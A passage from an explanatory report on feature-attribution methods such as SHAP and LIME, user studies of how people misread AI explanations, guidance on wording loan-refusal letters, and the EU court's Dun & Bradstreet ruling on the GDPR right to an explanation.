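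Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude from differences like these that the uniqueness result loses its meaning, because a model can be turned into a game in many ways, even though each game has only one Shapley value. They propose a version called Baseline Shapley, which has its own uniqueness proof.

The conditional version has defenders. Kumar and colleagues cite Adler and others, who want to know when one feature stands in for another. If a lender's model uses postcodes that reveal race, a method that gives race a bar can expose a problem that the interventional version would miss. But the bars then depend on which features the chart includes. Suppose the bank recorded savings twice, in euros and in dollars, and the formula used only the euros. If the other inputs were independent, the conditional version would split the applicant's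 savings bar of −3 into two bars of −1.5. Income, at −2, would become the longest bar towards refusal, although nothing about the decision had changed.

The weakness of the interventional version is that it can combine values that never occur together. If a model uses income, debt and the ratio between them, the software may test it on made-up applicants whose ratio does not match their income and debt. The model's training data contained no such applicants, but its outputs for them still affect the bars. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others in which a model discriminated against real people but not in artificial cases like these, so its KernelSHAP chart did not show the discrimination.

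Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22. The choice is easier once somebody has decided which question to ask. An input that the model ignores plays no part in how it calculates a score, and changing that input cannot change the decision. The conditional version can still give such an input a bar, so it does not reliably support either reading. It shows what an observer could learn about the likely output from each feature, which is useful to someone looking for stand-ins for race.

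Correlated inputs cause another problem when a bank retrains its model. If income and savings usually rise together, the old model may rely mostly on income and the new one, equally accurate, mostly on savings. Researchers call a collection of about equally good models a *Rashomon set*. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under these conditions no ranking of features can be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete. Averaging over many models restores stability, but the ranking is then incomplete because it no longer orders the correlated features against each other.

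Stability matters to a scientist who wants to know which features predict default in general. But the bank used one particular model to refuse the applicant, and an average over models it never used would not explain her refusal. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) similarly argues that explanations should show how competing models differ.

### From a bar to a change

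People naturally use a chart to work out what would happen if a feature changed. Kumar and colleagues give an example where this goes wrong. A model with one input x gives the score 2 − (x − 1)², and x has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, while the average score is 0, so x gets a bar of +2. A score of 2 is the maximum, but the person might take the bar to mean that a higher x would raise it.

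In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this can happen with any method that is complete and *linear*. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each bar depends only on that feature's function. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from a reference to the case. The theorem also assumes that the reference group includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the model could be any of a fairly rich class, such as neural networks of reasonable size.

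Someone then tries to tell from a bar which of two behaviours the model has near the case, for instance whether its output rises or falls as income goes up. The quality of this test depends on its sensitivity and specificity, which are the rates at which it correctly recognises each behaviour in the worst case. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin, which has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, does just as well.

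When a model has only one input, such as income, the Shapley bar is the output for the case minus the average output. Two models can give the same outputs for everybody who earns about €40,000 but different bars, because their outputs for the rich differ and this changes the average. Two models can also give the same bar when one's output rises with income around €40,000 and the other's falls, if their outputs at other incomes are adjusted. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the case and any size of bar, some model in the class has both.

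This is a worst-case result, and the chart might be more reliable for real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. For a family of simple curves with randomly chosen coefficients, the bar had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and changed features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were little better than guessing, both for deciding whether to raise or lower a feature and for telling whether the output was sensitive to it. LIME and plain slopes could do better on simple tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

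The theorem does not apply to linear models. For the loan formula, a reader can recover the weight by dividing a bar by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference average. In the chart for all applicants, +4 divided by (1 − 2) gives −4 for missed payments. The reader must know the averages, and the method fails if the applicant's value equals the average, because the bar is then zero. The theorem also does not apply to extremely small changes, for which the model's slope at the case gives the right answer.

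The theorem concerns what people can infer about a model's behaviour near the case from attribution methods that are complete and linear. Sarpong and Commey summarise it too broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. A Shapley chart still correctly divides up the difference between the case and the reference. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) comes closer to a general criticism of the usual requirements, arguing formally that they tend to produce similar attributions.

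Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that people first decide exactly what they want to know, then run the model many times with the relevant changes. The bank has to do this anyway for a why-explanation.

### Which reading a chart supports

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) comes close to stating the ambiguity between how and why. It holds that heatmaps, which are feature-influence charts for images, and LIME can answer questions about what a system does and why, but that learning how requires looking inside the system for the intermediate states between input and output. This is a good argument against reading a chart as a how-explanation, since a chart has no bars for intermediate states. However, the paper's "why" is about regularities in the world and does not require a foil. For example, if a heatmap for a tank-recognition system highlights clouds, it shows that the system has learned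 about the weather instead of tanks.

Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, identify two ways people can read a SHAP chart. The first, "because X = x, therefore Y = y", resembles a step in a process. The second is the counterfactual that the output would have been different without that value of X. They also warn that readers can mistake a fact about the model for one about the world. A bar for being over 55 may show why a program predicted long-term unemployment, but it does not establish that age causes unemployment.

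Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues argue in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) that small technical changes to a method can alter what counts as an explanation. Plain slopes describe the model at one input, whereas Integrated Gradients explains an input only in relation to a reference point. This difference is easy to miss when both methods produce the same kind of coloured picture.

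The methods support the two readings under different conditions:

| Method | "This is how the model built up the score" | "These are the reasons for this decision rather than the other" |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | True of the imitation. True of the model only if it is itself close to linear around the case. | The bars suggest which way small changes would move the output. They do not show which change would reach the foil. |
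| Shapley values, interventional | True only if the model is a sum of separate terms and the reference makes each bar equal to its term, as all zeros does in the loan formula. | True of the difference from the reference. For a decision, the reference should have the foil as its outcome. A bar equals the effect of restoring the reference value if the model is a sum of separate terms. |
| Shapley values, conditional | Not reliable, because an input that the model ignores can get a bar. | Not reliable, for the same reason. |

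Under these conditions, the applicant's second chart gives a correct why-explanation. Its reference group got loans, the formula is a sum, and replacing her missed payment with the group's average of none raises her score from 7 to 11. If the bank replaced the formula with a neural network, the three bars would still add up, but the bank would have to run the network again before telling her that the missed payment made the difference.

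A reader can't tell from the bars whether these conditions hold, though the chart's maker usually knows. Sarpong and Commey therefore want studies to report the choices behind their charts, including the reference and how the method treats an absent feature. Reporting these choices matters in practice because different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and others of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement may arise because the methods answer different questions.

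## What users take an explanation to say

An accurate explanation can still leave its reader with a false belief. *Over-interpretation* means drawing a conclusion from an explanation that the explanation does not contain. The refused loan applicant would over-interpret her chart if she saw a long bar for savings and concluded that the bank distrusts people without savings. Researchers have found that people over-interpret charts, counterfactuals and even unlabelled numbers. Most of their experiments did not study how- and why-explanations as such, so applying each result to confusion between the two requires care.

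### Conclusions the explanation does not contain

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 adults in the United Kingdom explanations of models that used measurements such as blood glucose and body mass index to sort people into high or low risk of a chronic disease. About half of the participants saw explanations of a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The others saw explanations of a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple tests. Both models are simple enough that the researchers could check every explanation against them and rule out inaccurate explanations as the source of a participant's mistake.

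Each participant saw four explanations, each about a different person and disease:

- *The whole model*: the formula with its weights, or a drawing of the tree.
- *A decision surface*: a picture of how one person's result would vary with two measurements if the others stayed the same.
- *A counterfactual*: for example, that with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29, this person's result would have been low risk.
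- *An importance chart*: a bar for each measurement, showing how much the model relied on it overall.

The whole model is a how-explanation, and the counterfactual is a why-explanation. The importance chart looks like a feature-influence chart, but its bars describe the model in general rather than a single output. They also don't show whether a measurement raises or lowers the risk.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them, so the right answer for the other was "cannot infer". After the importance chart, for example, the statement they could not judge was that a higher BMI and more insulin would raise the predicted risk. After the counterfactual, it was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven factors for this person's result. Participants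 also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

| Explanation | Right about what it stated | Right about what it left open | Confidence about what it left open, compared with what it stated | Confidence of people who were wrong about what it left open, compared with those who were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | Below 39% | Lower | No clear difference |
| Importance chart | 68% | Below 39% | No clear difference | Higher |
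| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% | Lower | No clear difference |
| Whole model | 50% | Below 39% | Lower | Higher |

With three options, guessing would be right 33% of the time. Participants did little better than that at recognising what even the counterfactual left open, and they did significantly worse with the other three explanations. Across all four, their average confidence fell only from 72 for what the explanation stated to 67 for what it left open, although they were right much less often about the latter.

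Understanding an explanation did not keep people from over-interpreting it. Participants who did well on statements about what the explanation said did not do significantly better on statements it left open. Participants found the decision surface and the importance chart easiest to understand, and Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people find easy are also the most misleading. More educated participants did somewhat better on both kinds of statement, but knowledge of machine learning made no significant difference.

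Users mistook each kind of explanation for the other. For example, someone who concludes from an importance chart that a higher BMI would raise the risk is treating the chart as a source of counterfactuals, while someone who concludes from a counterfactual that BMI and glucose mattered most is treating it as an importance chart. This is close to confusing how- and why-explanations, but not quite the same, because neither a counterfactual nor a ranking of features describes a process.

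Some of the wrong answers may have causes other than misreading. Many people know that a high BMI goes with diabetes, so they could have agreed with the statement about BMI without getting the idea from the chart. People may also dislike answering "cannot infer" in a quiz. On average, participants chose it fewer than two times out of eight, although it was the right answer four times. The statements also varied in difficulty, which makes it harder to compare the four explanations.

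One statement about the decision tree, that blood pressure had "the most impact" on one person's result, was ambiguous. Xuan and colleagues count this as impossible to infer, because importance in a tree depends on how well each test separates the training cases, and the drawing does not show that. But the drawing did show that raising this person's blood pressure to 130 would have changed the result, while raising their BMI to 38 would not. A participant who took "impact" to mean "what would make the difference" had some reason to answer "true". Xuan and colleagues would have counted this participant as over-interpreting a how-explanation, when the participant had used it to answer a why-question.

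### From a few cases to the whole model

Each set of Shapley values explains one output, but people may use several sets to form a picture of the whole model. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested how reliable that picture is. They suspected an *illusion of explanatory depth*, a tendency first found with everyday objects. People believe they know how a bicycle or a crossbow works until someone asks them to explain it.

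Participants played private lenders on an invented lending platform and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. The predictions came from a random forest, a model that combined the votes of 100 decision trees. Cells in the table were red if a value raised the risk above the average of 32% and blue if the value lowered the risk, with stronger colours for larger Shapley values. In one request, having three or more dependants lowered the risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could load other requests or make up their own to see what the model would predict.

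Forty people did this under supervision by video call, and 107 did it alone online. Most said they had no practical knowledge of AI. They rated their own understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages:

| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without Shapley values | Not included | 4.33 |
| After exploring the table with Shapley values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an account of how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
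| After answering eight questions about its predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the correct answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The Shapley values made the online participants feel that they understood the model better. But on average they answered only 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, and the supervised group 2.85, where guessing would have given 1.86. By the end, 72% of the online participants and 63% of the supervised ones rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the table. The online group's average rating fell below its level before they had seen any Shapley values.

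People can be expected to lower their ratings after a poor test result, so it is more telling that the online participants did not notice the problem earlier. Neither writing an account of the model nor answering the questions changed their ratings much. The supervised participants explored the table for longer, 9.8 minutes on average compared with 3.8, and their ratings had already dropped after they had to write down what they had learned.

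Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked, which gives some idea of what went wrong. Several tried to turn unusual cases into rules. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that another feature also mattered. Some assumed that each feature always pushed the risk in one direction, for example that more dependants always meant more risk. When they found a case that broke this pattern, they judged the model "illogical".

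Each coloured cell was part of an answer to the question "Why this risk rather than the average?" Participants combined many such answers into a general how-explanation and overestimated how good it was. Chromik and colleagues had expected this, partly because of what psychologists call *label/mechanism confusion*. People who can name the parts of a thing easily assume they know how the parts work together. Similarly, a lender who knows which columns the model uses and has seen their effects in a few cases may feel they know how it reaches all its predictions.

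This does not prove that participants mistook one kind of explanation for the other. The researchers had asked them to work out how the model behaved, so they may have done what they could with the material they had. No group took the test without Shapley values, so it is also unclear whether the values helped people predict the model's outputs.

Technical training does not seem to be a reliable safeguard. Chromik and colleagues report that, in a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, even data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the tools' visual explanations at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in data or models. The tools encouraged quick judgements instead of careful analysis. Chromik and colleagues also cite a 2018 study of fraud detection by Collaris and others, in which users did not question the validity of explanations for single cases, even when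 the researchers provoked them to. Both studies found a lack of scrutiny, which can occur whether an engineer takes a chart as a how-explanation or as a why-explanation.

### From the model to the world

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether people think a counterfactual about a model's output also describes what would change the world.

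In the first experiment, 93 people imagined that their friend Tom had asked for advice on getting a higher salary. They considered nine factors. Some could plausibly raise a salary, such as an advanced degree. Others seemed irrelevant, such as owning an office plant, and some were more likely to result from a high salary, such as renting a penthouse.

The researchers divided participants into three groups. The first heard nothing about AI. The second learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third learned this and also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

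Everyone then answered two main questions about each factor, on a scale from 0 to 100. The prediction question was whether they would expect people with an office plant, for example, to earn more. The action question was whether they would recommend that Tom buy an office plant in the hope of increasing his salary, and Tešić and Hahn used it to measure beliefs about causes.

People who had read the counterfactuals were significantly more willing to recommend the actions than either of the other groups. Their expectations about who earns more did not differ significantly from those of the group that knew only the prediction. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed what people thought would raise a salary, but not how well they thought the factors predicted one. However, the groups' recommendations did not differ significantly for an advanced degree or for the sector Tom worked in.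 Most people already thought these affected salaries, so the counterfactuals could change few minds.

The second experiment repeated the first with 271 people and added a warning for half of each group. Those who read counterfactuals were warned that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with a higher salary need not cause it, and that the explanations also described these correlations. They saw the warning before the task and again before the questions. Without the warning, counterfactuals had the same effect as in the first experiment. Readers of counterfactuals who saw the warning were significantly less willing to recommend the actions than those who didn't, and no more willing than people who had seen only the prediction.

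These participants took a correct why-explanation of a prediction for an explanation of Tom's salary, which is a different mistake from confusing a why-explanation with a how-explanation. If Tom had bought a plant, he would have changed the prediction but not his salary. The difference between explaining a prediction and explaining what it predicts is easy to miss in the case of a loan, because the bank's formula decides who gets one. The applicant would have got the loan if she had saved another €10,000. But she could make a similar mistake if she concluded from her refusal that missing a payment makes people default later.

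The effect in the first experiment was relatively small, and the set-up may have encouraged it. The instructions described the AI system as something participants had found while looking for ways to help Tom, so they had reason to treat its output as advice. The nine counterfactuals also came from the researchers, not from a real model. Together they describe a very strange model, in which a smartwatch or a ski trip would be enough to lift Tom over £30,000, which makes it more striking that people became more willing to recommend such things. The warning clearly helped, but it came just before questions about the mistake it described, an advantage that a warning on a real letter would not have.

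### Numbers without labels

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, went further and gave people explanations with almost nothing to interpret. Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. All three made exactly the same moves, and differed only in what they displayed:

- One gave reasons in ordinary language, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders.
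- Another announced its actions, such as "I will stand still."
- The last displayed five unlabelled numbers.

The numbers were *Q-values*, which estimate how useful each available action would be in the long run. The robots always took the action with the highest value. With labels and that rule, the numbers would have been a correct how-explanation of the last step of each decision, though they would not have shown how training led to those values. Without the labels, participants had only part of a how-explanation.

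The reasons had a much looser connection to the process. Ehsan and colleagues generated them with a language-translation method designed to produce plausible explanations like those a person might give while doing the same thing. They say these explain the "why" behind an action, but the example about the boulders includes no alternative and is mainly about the robot's goal.

The participants were 96 students on a university AI course and 83 people with no knowledge of AI or programming. They ranked the robots on understandability, intelligence, friendliness, their confidence in each robot's ability, and their willingness to give it another chance after a failure. Overall, the robot that gave reasons ranked first in both groups. The people without AI knowledge mostly preferred the announcements to the numbers. The students' odds of ranking the numbers higher were about twice as high as theirs.

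The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, yet they ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent. Their comments suggest that they took the numbers as evidence of an algorithm, although all three robots used the same one. A few worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest number. Others could make no sense of the numbers but expected to use them later to find faults. One student thought that someone with some understanding of the numbers would find them the most useful output for analysing "what it is doing and why".

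Some people without AI training reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. One considered the robot intelligent because its output was impossible to understand. This group had no clear preference among the three robots on intelligence, although it ranked the one that gave numbers last on everything else.

Of all the participants' comments in these experiments, the student's remark about "what it is doing and why" comes closest to expecting one kind of explanation to supply the other. The Q-values could show which action the robot rated highest, but not why it rated that action above another. However, this was one comment among many, and it was about what the numbers might show after further study. The numbers were also unlabelled, so the rankings measure people's impressions of a robot, not whether they understood what it displayed. A labelled table of Q-values might have produced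 different results.

### A model treated as somebody with reasons

One possible cause of these mistakes is the way people explain each other's behaviour. They usually explain a person's action by what she believed and wanted. Jacovi and colleagues argue that people apply these *folk concepts of behaviour* to models as well. Xuan and colleagues cite them for the idea that this is why readers can take an explanation to mean something other than what it was supposed to convey.

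The idea fits the counterfactual results well. Suppose a human loan officer told the applicant, "With another €10,000 in savings, I would have said yes." She could reasonably conclude that savings mattered a great deal to him, because people tend to mention what mattered most to them. An algorithm may select savings only because that was the smallest change by its measure of distance. Similarly, if a knowledgeable friend said he would expect Tom to earn more with an office plant, a listener would naturally suppose that the friend knew something about plants and pay.

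Participants also talked about the models as if they were people. One student in Ehsan and colleagues' study thought the robot with the numbers seemed to be "trying very hard". Calling a lending model "illogical" treats it as a person who reasons badly, when it may be a random forest in which the effect of one feature depends on the others.

However, such remarks may only be figures of speech, and there are other possible causes. Xuan and colleagues suggest confirmation bias, which could lead people to assume that a feature in an explanation must also be the most important one. The illusion of explanatory depth that Chromik and colleagues discuss does not require folk concepts of behaviour either, since people also overestimate their understanding of bicycles, which they don't think of as having beliefs.

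These accounts make different predictions. If people think of a model as having reasons, they should misread charts mainly as statements of what the model cared about. If they assume that knowing the parts means knowing the mechanism, they should misread charts mainly as how-explanations. None of the experiments tested these predictions against each other.

If people treat machines as having purposes, they should like explanations that mention purposes. Gyevnar and colleagues had 54 people write explanations of what self-driving cars did, and 382 people rate them. Explanations in terms of purposes got higher ratings than counterfactual ones. This agrees with Jacovi and colleagues' account, and it also suggests that people do not always value contrast most in an explanation.

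But this support is only partial. People expect artefacts in general, including baking tools, to have purposes, so the raters may have had in mind what the car was for, without thinking it had beliefs or wishes. A car changing lanes is visibly going somewhere, which makes a purpose easier to see than in a credit score. The ratings also show only which explanations people thought were good, not what they concluded from them, so somebody who prefers "to let the other car in" may still have an accurate idea of how the car works.

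### What nobody asked the participants

None of these experimenters asked participants which kind of explanation they thought they had received. People drew conclusions that the explanations did not support, but the results do not show how often they mistook a why-explanation for a how-explanation, or the reverse. Someone who wrongly predicts a model's output may have misunderstood the process, misjudged which feature makes the difference, or forgotten the chart.

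The refused applicant's chart suggests a way to find out. When the bank compared her with all its applicants, the bar for her savings was −3. An experimenter could show people this chart, with its reference group, and ask which of these statements they accept:

1. **The formula took three points off her score because of her savings.** This treats the bar as part of a how-explanation, and it is false. The formula added three points for her €10,000.
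2. **With the savings of an average applicant, she would have scored three points more.** This treats the bar as part of a why-explanation. It is true for the bank's formula, and those three points would have got her the loan.
3. **The bank has good grounds for preferring applicants with more savings.** This treats the bar as part of a justification, which the chart does not contain.

Someone who accepted only the second statement would have read the chart correctly. Someone who accepted both would have understood the comparison with the average applicant but mistaken the bar for a step in the formula's calculation. The experimenter could then repeat the test with a more complicated model, for which even the second statement might not be true.

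A study proposed at AMCIS 2026, an information-systems conference, would compare importance and counterfactual explanations, but it has no results yet. Unless it includes questions like these, it may show which format people understand better, but not which kind of explanation they believe they are reading.

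## Wording an explanation and meeting legal duties

The person who makes a feature-influence chart usually knows which question it answers and can explain this in a few lines of text. A bank has reason to write those lines carefully, because the applicant will probably read them at home with no clerk to ask, and because European and American law both set minimum standards for what lenders tell the people they refuse.

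### Labelling the loan chart

Suppose the refused applicant opens her letter and finds this:

| What influenced your result | |
|---|---|
| Income | −2 |
| Savings | −3 |
| Missed payments | +4 |

These are the bars from the comparison with all the bank's applicants, and they are correct. But "influenced" could describe either a how-explanation or a why-explanation, and the chart doesn't show the starting point for the numbers. She could easily conclude that the bank gave her four points for missing a payment.

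A bar chart's label has to tell the reader what she can't work out from the bars. It should state the question the explanation answers and name the foil or, for a chart of differences, the reference group and its score. It should also rule out the wrong conclusions she is most likely to draw.

The bank can't turn this chart into a how-explanation by giving it a better title, because the formula never took three points off for her savings. It has to replace the bars with the terms of her own sum:

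> **How did the bank calculate my score?**
>
> The formula gave you 8 points for your income of €40,000 and 3 points for your savings of €10,000. It took off 4 points for one missed payment. That makes 7, and we lend to people who score 10 or more. This is the whole calculation. It does not compare you with other applicants or give our reasons for scoring applications this way.

In a why-explanation the bars can still show differences, but the reference group has to change to people who only just got a loan, as in the second of her two charts:

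> **Why did the bank refuse me when it accepted others by a small margin?**
>
> Those applicants scored 11.5 on average, and you scored 7. The table shows where the difference comes from.
>
> | | You | Their average | Difference in points |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −4 |
> | Savings | €10,000 | €15,000 | −1.5 |
> | Income | €40,000 | €35,000 | +1 |
>
> With no missed payment and the same income and savings, you would have scored 11 and got the loan. If only your savings had been different, at €15,000, you would have scored 8.5 and we would still have refused.
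>
> The differences depend on the applicants we chose to compare you with, and they are not the points that make up your score. We may change the formula, so they don't guarantee the result of a future application.

The two sentences below the table matter as much as the table, because the table explains the gap between two scores and the applicant asked about a decision. The bank has to recalculate her score to find out which difference was enough to change the decision. Without the sentence about savings, she might take each negative figure as a separate reason for the refusal.

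Comparing an applicant with a group average instead of another customer also avoids disclosing that customer's personal data. The most direct answer to "Why did you accept my sister?", for example, would tell the applicant what her sister earns.

Word choice helps to keep the two letters distinct. "Gave" and "took off" describe steps in a calculation, while "compared with" and "difference" signal a contrast. "Influenced", "contributed" and "due to" fit either letter. Even researchers can use ambiguous wording, as Xuan and colleagues did when they asked participants which factor had "the most impact".

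The warnings should name particular mistakes. An applicant who reads "This explanation may be incomplete" can't tell which conclusion to avoid. Tešić and Hahn's warning named the mistake and worked, but participants read it just before answering the test questions. That timing is a reason to print a warning next to the figures it concerns instead of on the back of the letter. Their result is only indirect evidence for the labels above, so a bank should test the labels on a few customers before sending them to thousands.

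If the bank used a neural network instead, it could not list separate points for each figure in its how-explanation. It might write, "A program trained on past loans combined your income, savings and payment record into one score. The effect of each figure depended on the others." This is true, though less informative than the sum. The bank could keep the table in its why-explanation, but it would have to run the network again to write the sentences below it. Anyone who labels a language model's self-explanation should also state whether anybody has checked it against what the model does.

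### Whether readers want a contrast

Experiments comparing contrastive explanations with fuller ones have had mixed results, although Miller's review might lead one to expect the letter with the contrast to do better.

Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, surveyed 698 adults in the United States in 2022. Each participant read one of six scenarios, such as a loan refusal, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and ranked six explanations of the decision. For the loan refusal, these were:

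- *Complete*: a list of all the customer's circumstances, from her credit score to her rent.
- *Counterfactual*: she would have got the loan if she had been employed and earned more than $40,000.
- *Contrast with another person*: she has no job and no income, while a customer who got a loan had both.
- *Contrast with the past*: two years ago she had a job and got a loan, and now she has no job.
- *Similar case, in brief*: how she differs from the most similar customer whom the bank also refused.
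- *Similar case, in full*: everything she has in common with such a customer.

Across all scenarios combined, the complete explanation came first and the brief similar case came last on every measure: sufficient detail, understandability, usefulness, trust and overall preference. Participants found it harder to pick out what was important in the complete explanation, but rated it the most helpful for understanding the decision.

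For the loan refusal, the complete explanation was less popular than in other scenarios, and participants liked the counterfactual and the contrast with another person best. Ahn and colleagues suggest that such explanations suit situations with a clear win or loss. In two other scenarios, a contrast did about as well as the complete explanation. One compared a late arrival predicted by a driving app with an ordinary journey without snow, and the other compared a user whom a program warned of heart disease with a user who was not at risk.

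The complete explanation's success does not show that people want how-explanations. It listed facts about the customer, such as that she was unemployed and single and had a good credit score, but not how the model used them. By the standard that Yao takes from Craver, it is a long list of entities with no activities. All three contrastive explanations were also short, so some participants may have ranked them lower because they wanted more information, and would have been happy with a longer contrastive explanation.

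The participants who ranked these explanations also only imagined receiving the decision, and Ahn and colleagues did not test what anyone had understood. The written comments suggest caution with such rankings. In 135 of them, participants judged explanations by the features they mentioned, and often favoured those that fitted what they already believed. One wrote that being unemployed was "the most critical problem". This person would probably have liked an explanation that named unemployment even if the model had ignored unemployment.

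Participants also disagreed about comparisons. Of the 77 who commented on them, 13 wanted none and 14 did not want to be compared with other people, while 17 liked a comparison with people similar to themselves. The second letter compares the applicant with other people, so some recipients will dislike it. For them, the bank could leave out the table and keep the sentences about what would have changed the decision.

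Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, worked with programs that choose their actions using explicit goals, beliefs and preferences. Because the program's own structure contains its reasons, software can extract an accurate explanation from it. One example is an agent that fetches coffee. It took its own staff card, went to the kitchen and made a cup. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

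1. It wanted kitchen coffee.
2. It had a card of its own.
3. A staff card was available.
4. Ann, whose office has a better machine, was out.
5. It preferred using its own card to borrowing one.
6. It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

If the question is "Why did you get your own card instead of borrowing a colleague's?", only the second and fifth remain. The software drops whatever the two options share, such as the wish for kitchen coffee, and keeps what affects the choice between them. When Winikoff ran this on 1,000 randomly generated agents, the typical contrastive answer stopped growing once full answers had more than about ten parts.

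Winikoff analysed 104 responses from the experiment with people. Participants read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, in three scenarios each. One group got full answers, another got contrastive answers, and a third got no explanation. At the end, everybody saw both kinds of answer and said which they preferred.

| Scenario | Preferred answer |
|---|---|
| Pancakes 1 and 2 | Contrastive |
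| Pancakes 3 | Full |
| Rescue 1 | Full |
| Rescue 2 and 3 | No significant difference |

Participants given contrastive answers and those given full ones did not differ significantly, in any of the six scenarios, in how they rated the quality of the explanation or in whether they thought it had the right amount of detail. Trust was higher with contrastive answers. On a five-point scale, the median was 3.5 with contrastive answers and 3.0 with full ones for the pancake robot, and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. Participants given contrastive answers also felt that they understood the system better in one scenario, but with six separate tests, a single result at p = 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

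More trust is an improvement only if the machine deserves it, and this experiment did not include a less trustworthy machine. The contrastive answers also did not produce significantly more trust than no explanation. In the two scenarios where people preferred the full answers, those who received them were less confident that the machine had done the right thing than those who received no explanation. Winikoff suspects that a long or complex explanation lowers confidence. A full answer may also give people more to disagree with, which might be a drawback for a bank but not for an auditor.

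In the third pancake scenario, the robot flipped a pancake, and the contrastive answer explained why it used its chosen method rather than the foil, throwing the pancake. This answer was no use to anyone who had not thought of throwing it. The software had also removed the fact that the pancake was ready to flip, because this was true of both methods. Winikoff thinks such mismatched foils may explain why preferences varied between scenarios, and recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

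Preferences and ratings may also not show how contrastive explanations help people. Winikoff describes an experiment by Omeiza and colleagues on self-driving cars, in which people who received contrastive explanations understood the car no better than those who received ordinary "why" explanations, but were significantly better at working out who was accountable for a collision or near miss. The bank's choice of explanation should therefore depend on what the applicant needs to do with the letter. If she wants to know whether to challenge the refusal, a contrast with the loan she did not get is a sensible choice, and the third pancake scenario is a reason to print that foil where she can see it.

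### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. An automatic refusal of an online loan application is one of the GDPR's examples. Until 2025 it was unclear whether a company could satisfy this right with a formula, a counterfactual or something else.

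A case from Austria settled part of the question. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, so it did not explain the refusal.

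A court in Vienna asked an expert what CK should receive. The expert listed the data about her that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company was also to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated with the same rule, so that she could check all this. Together, this information would have given her a complete how-explanation.

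In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set a different standard. A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Merely providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not concise and intelligible enough. The company also can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

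A printout of a neural network's weights would therefore fail, however faithful it was. But a national court could reasonably accept the first letter to the applicant as a description of the procedure. The Court objected to the *mere* communication of a *complex* formula, and the bank's formula in that letter has three simple terms, with the applicant's own figures filled in.

The words "actually applied" rule out a letter that gives a plausible story instead of the true process. Dun & Bradstreet had reported one result to CK, but the profiling behind the refusal seemed to have led to another. The Court held that if the Austrian court confirmed this discrepancy, the company would have to explain it.

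The judgment also allows the national court, in a profiling case like this one, to find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. Such a counterfactual is a why-explanation in this report's terms, and the second letter's sentence about the missed payment is an example.

It is less clear whether such a sentence is enough by itself. On one reading, a company can meet the whole duty with counterfactuals. On a narrower reading, they satisfy only the demand for a clear form, and the company must still describe the procedure and principles it applied. The narrower reading fits the Court's final ruling better, since the ruling repeats the words about procedure and principles and does not mention varying the data. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is even more cautious. It states that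 information about varying the data "could in particular be appropriate" and that the company must describe both which data it used and how it used them. But the press release is not binding, and the judgment leaves the assessment to the national court.

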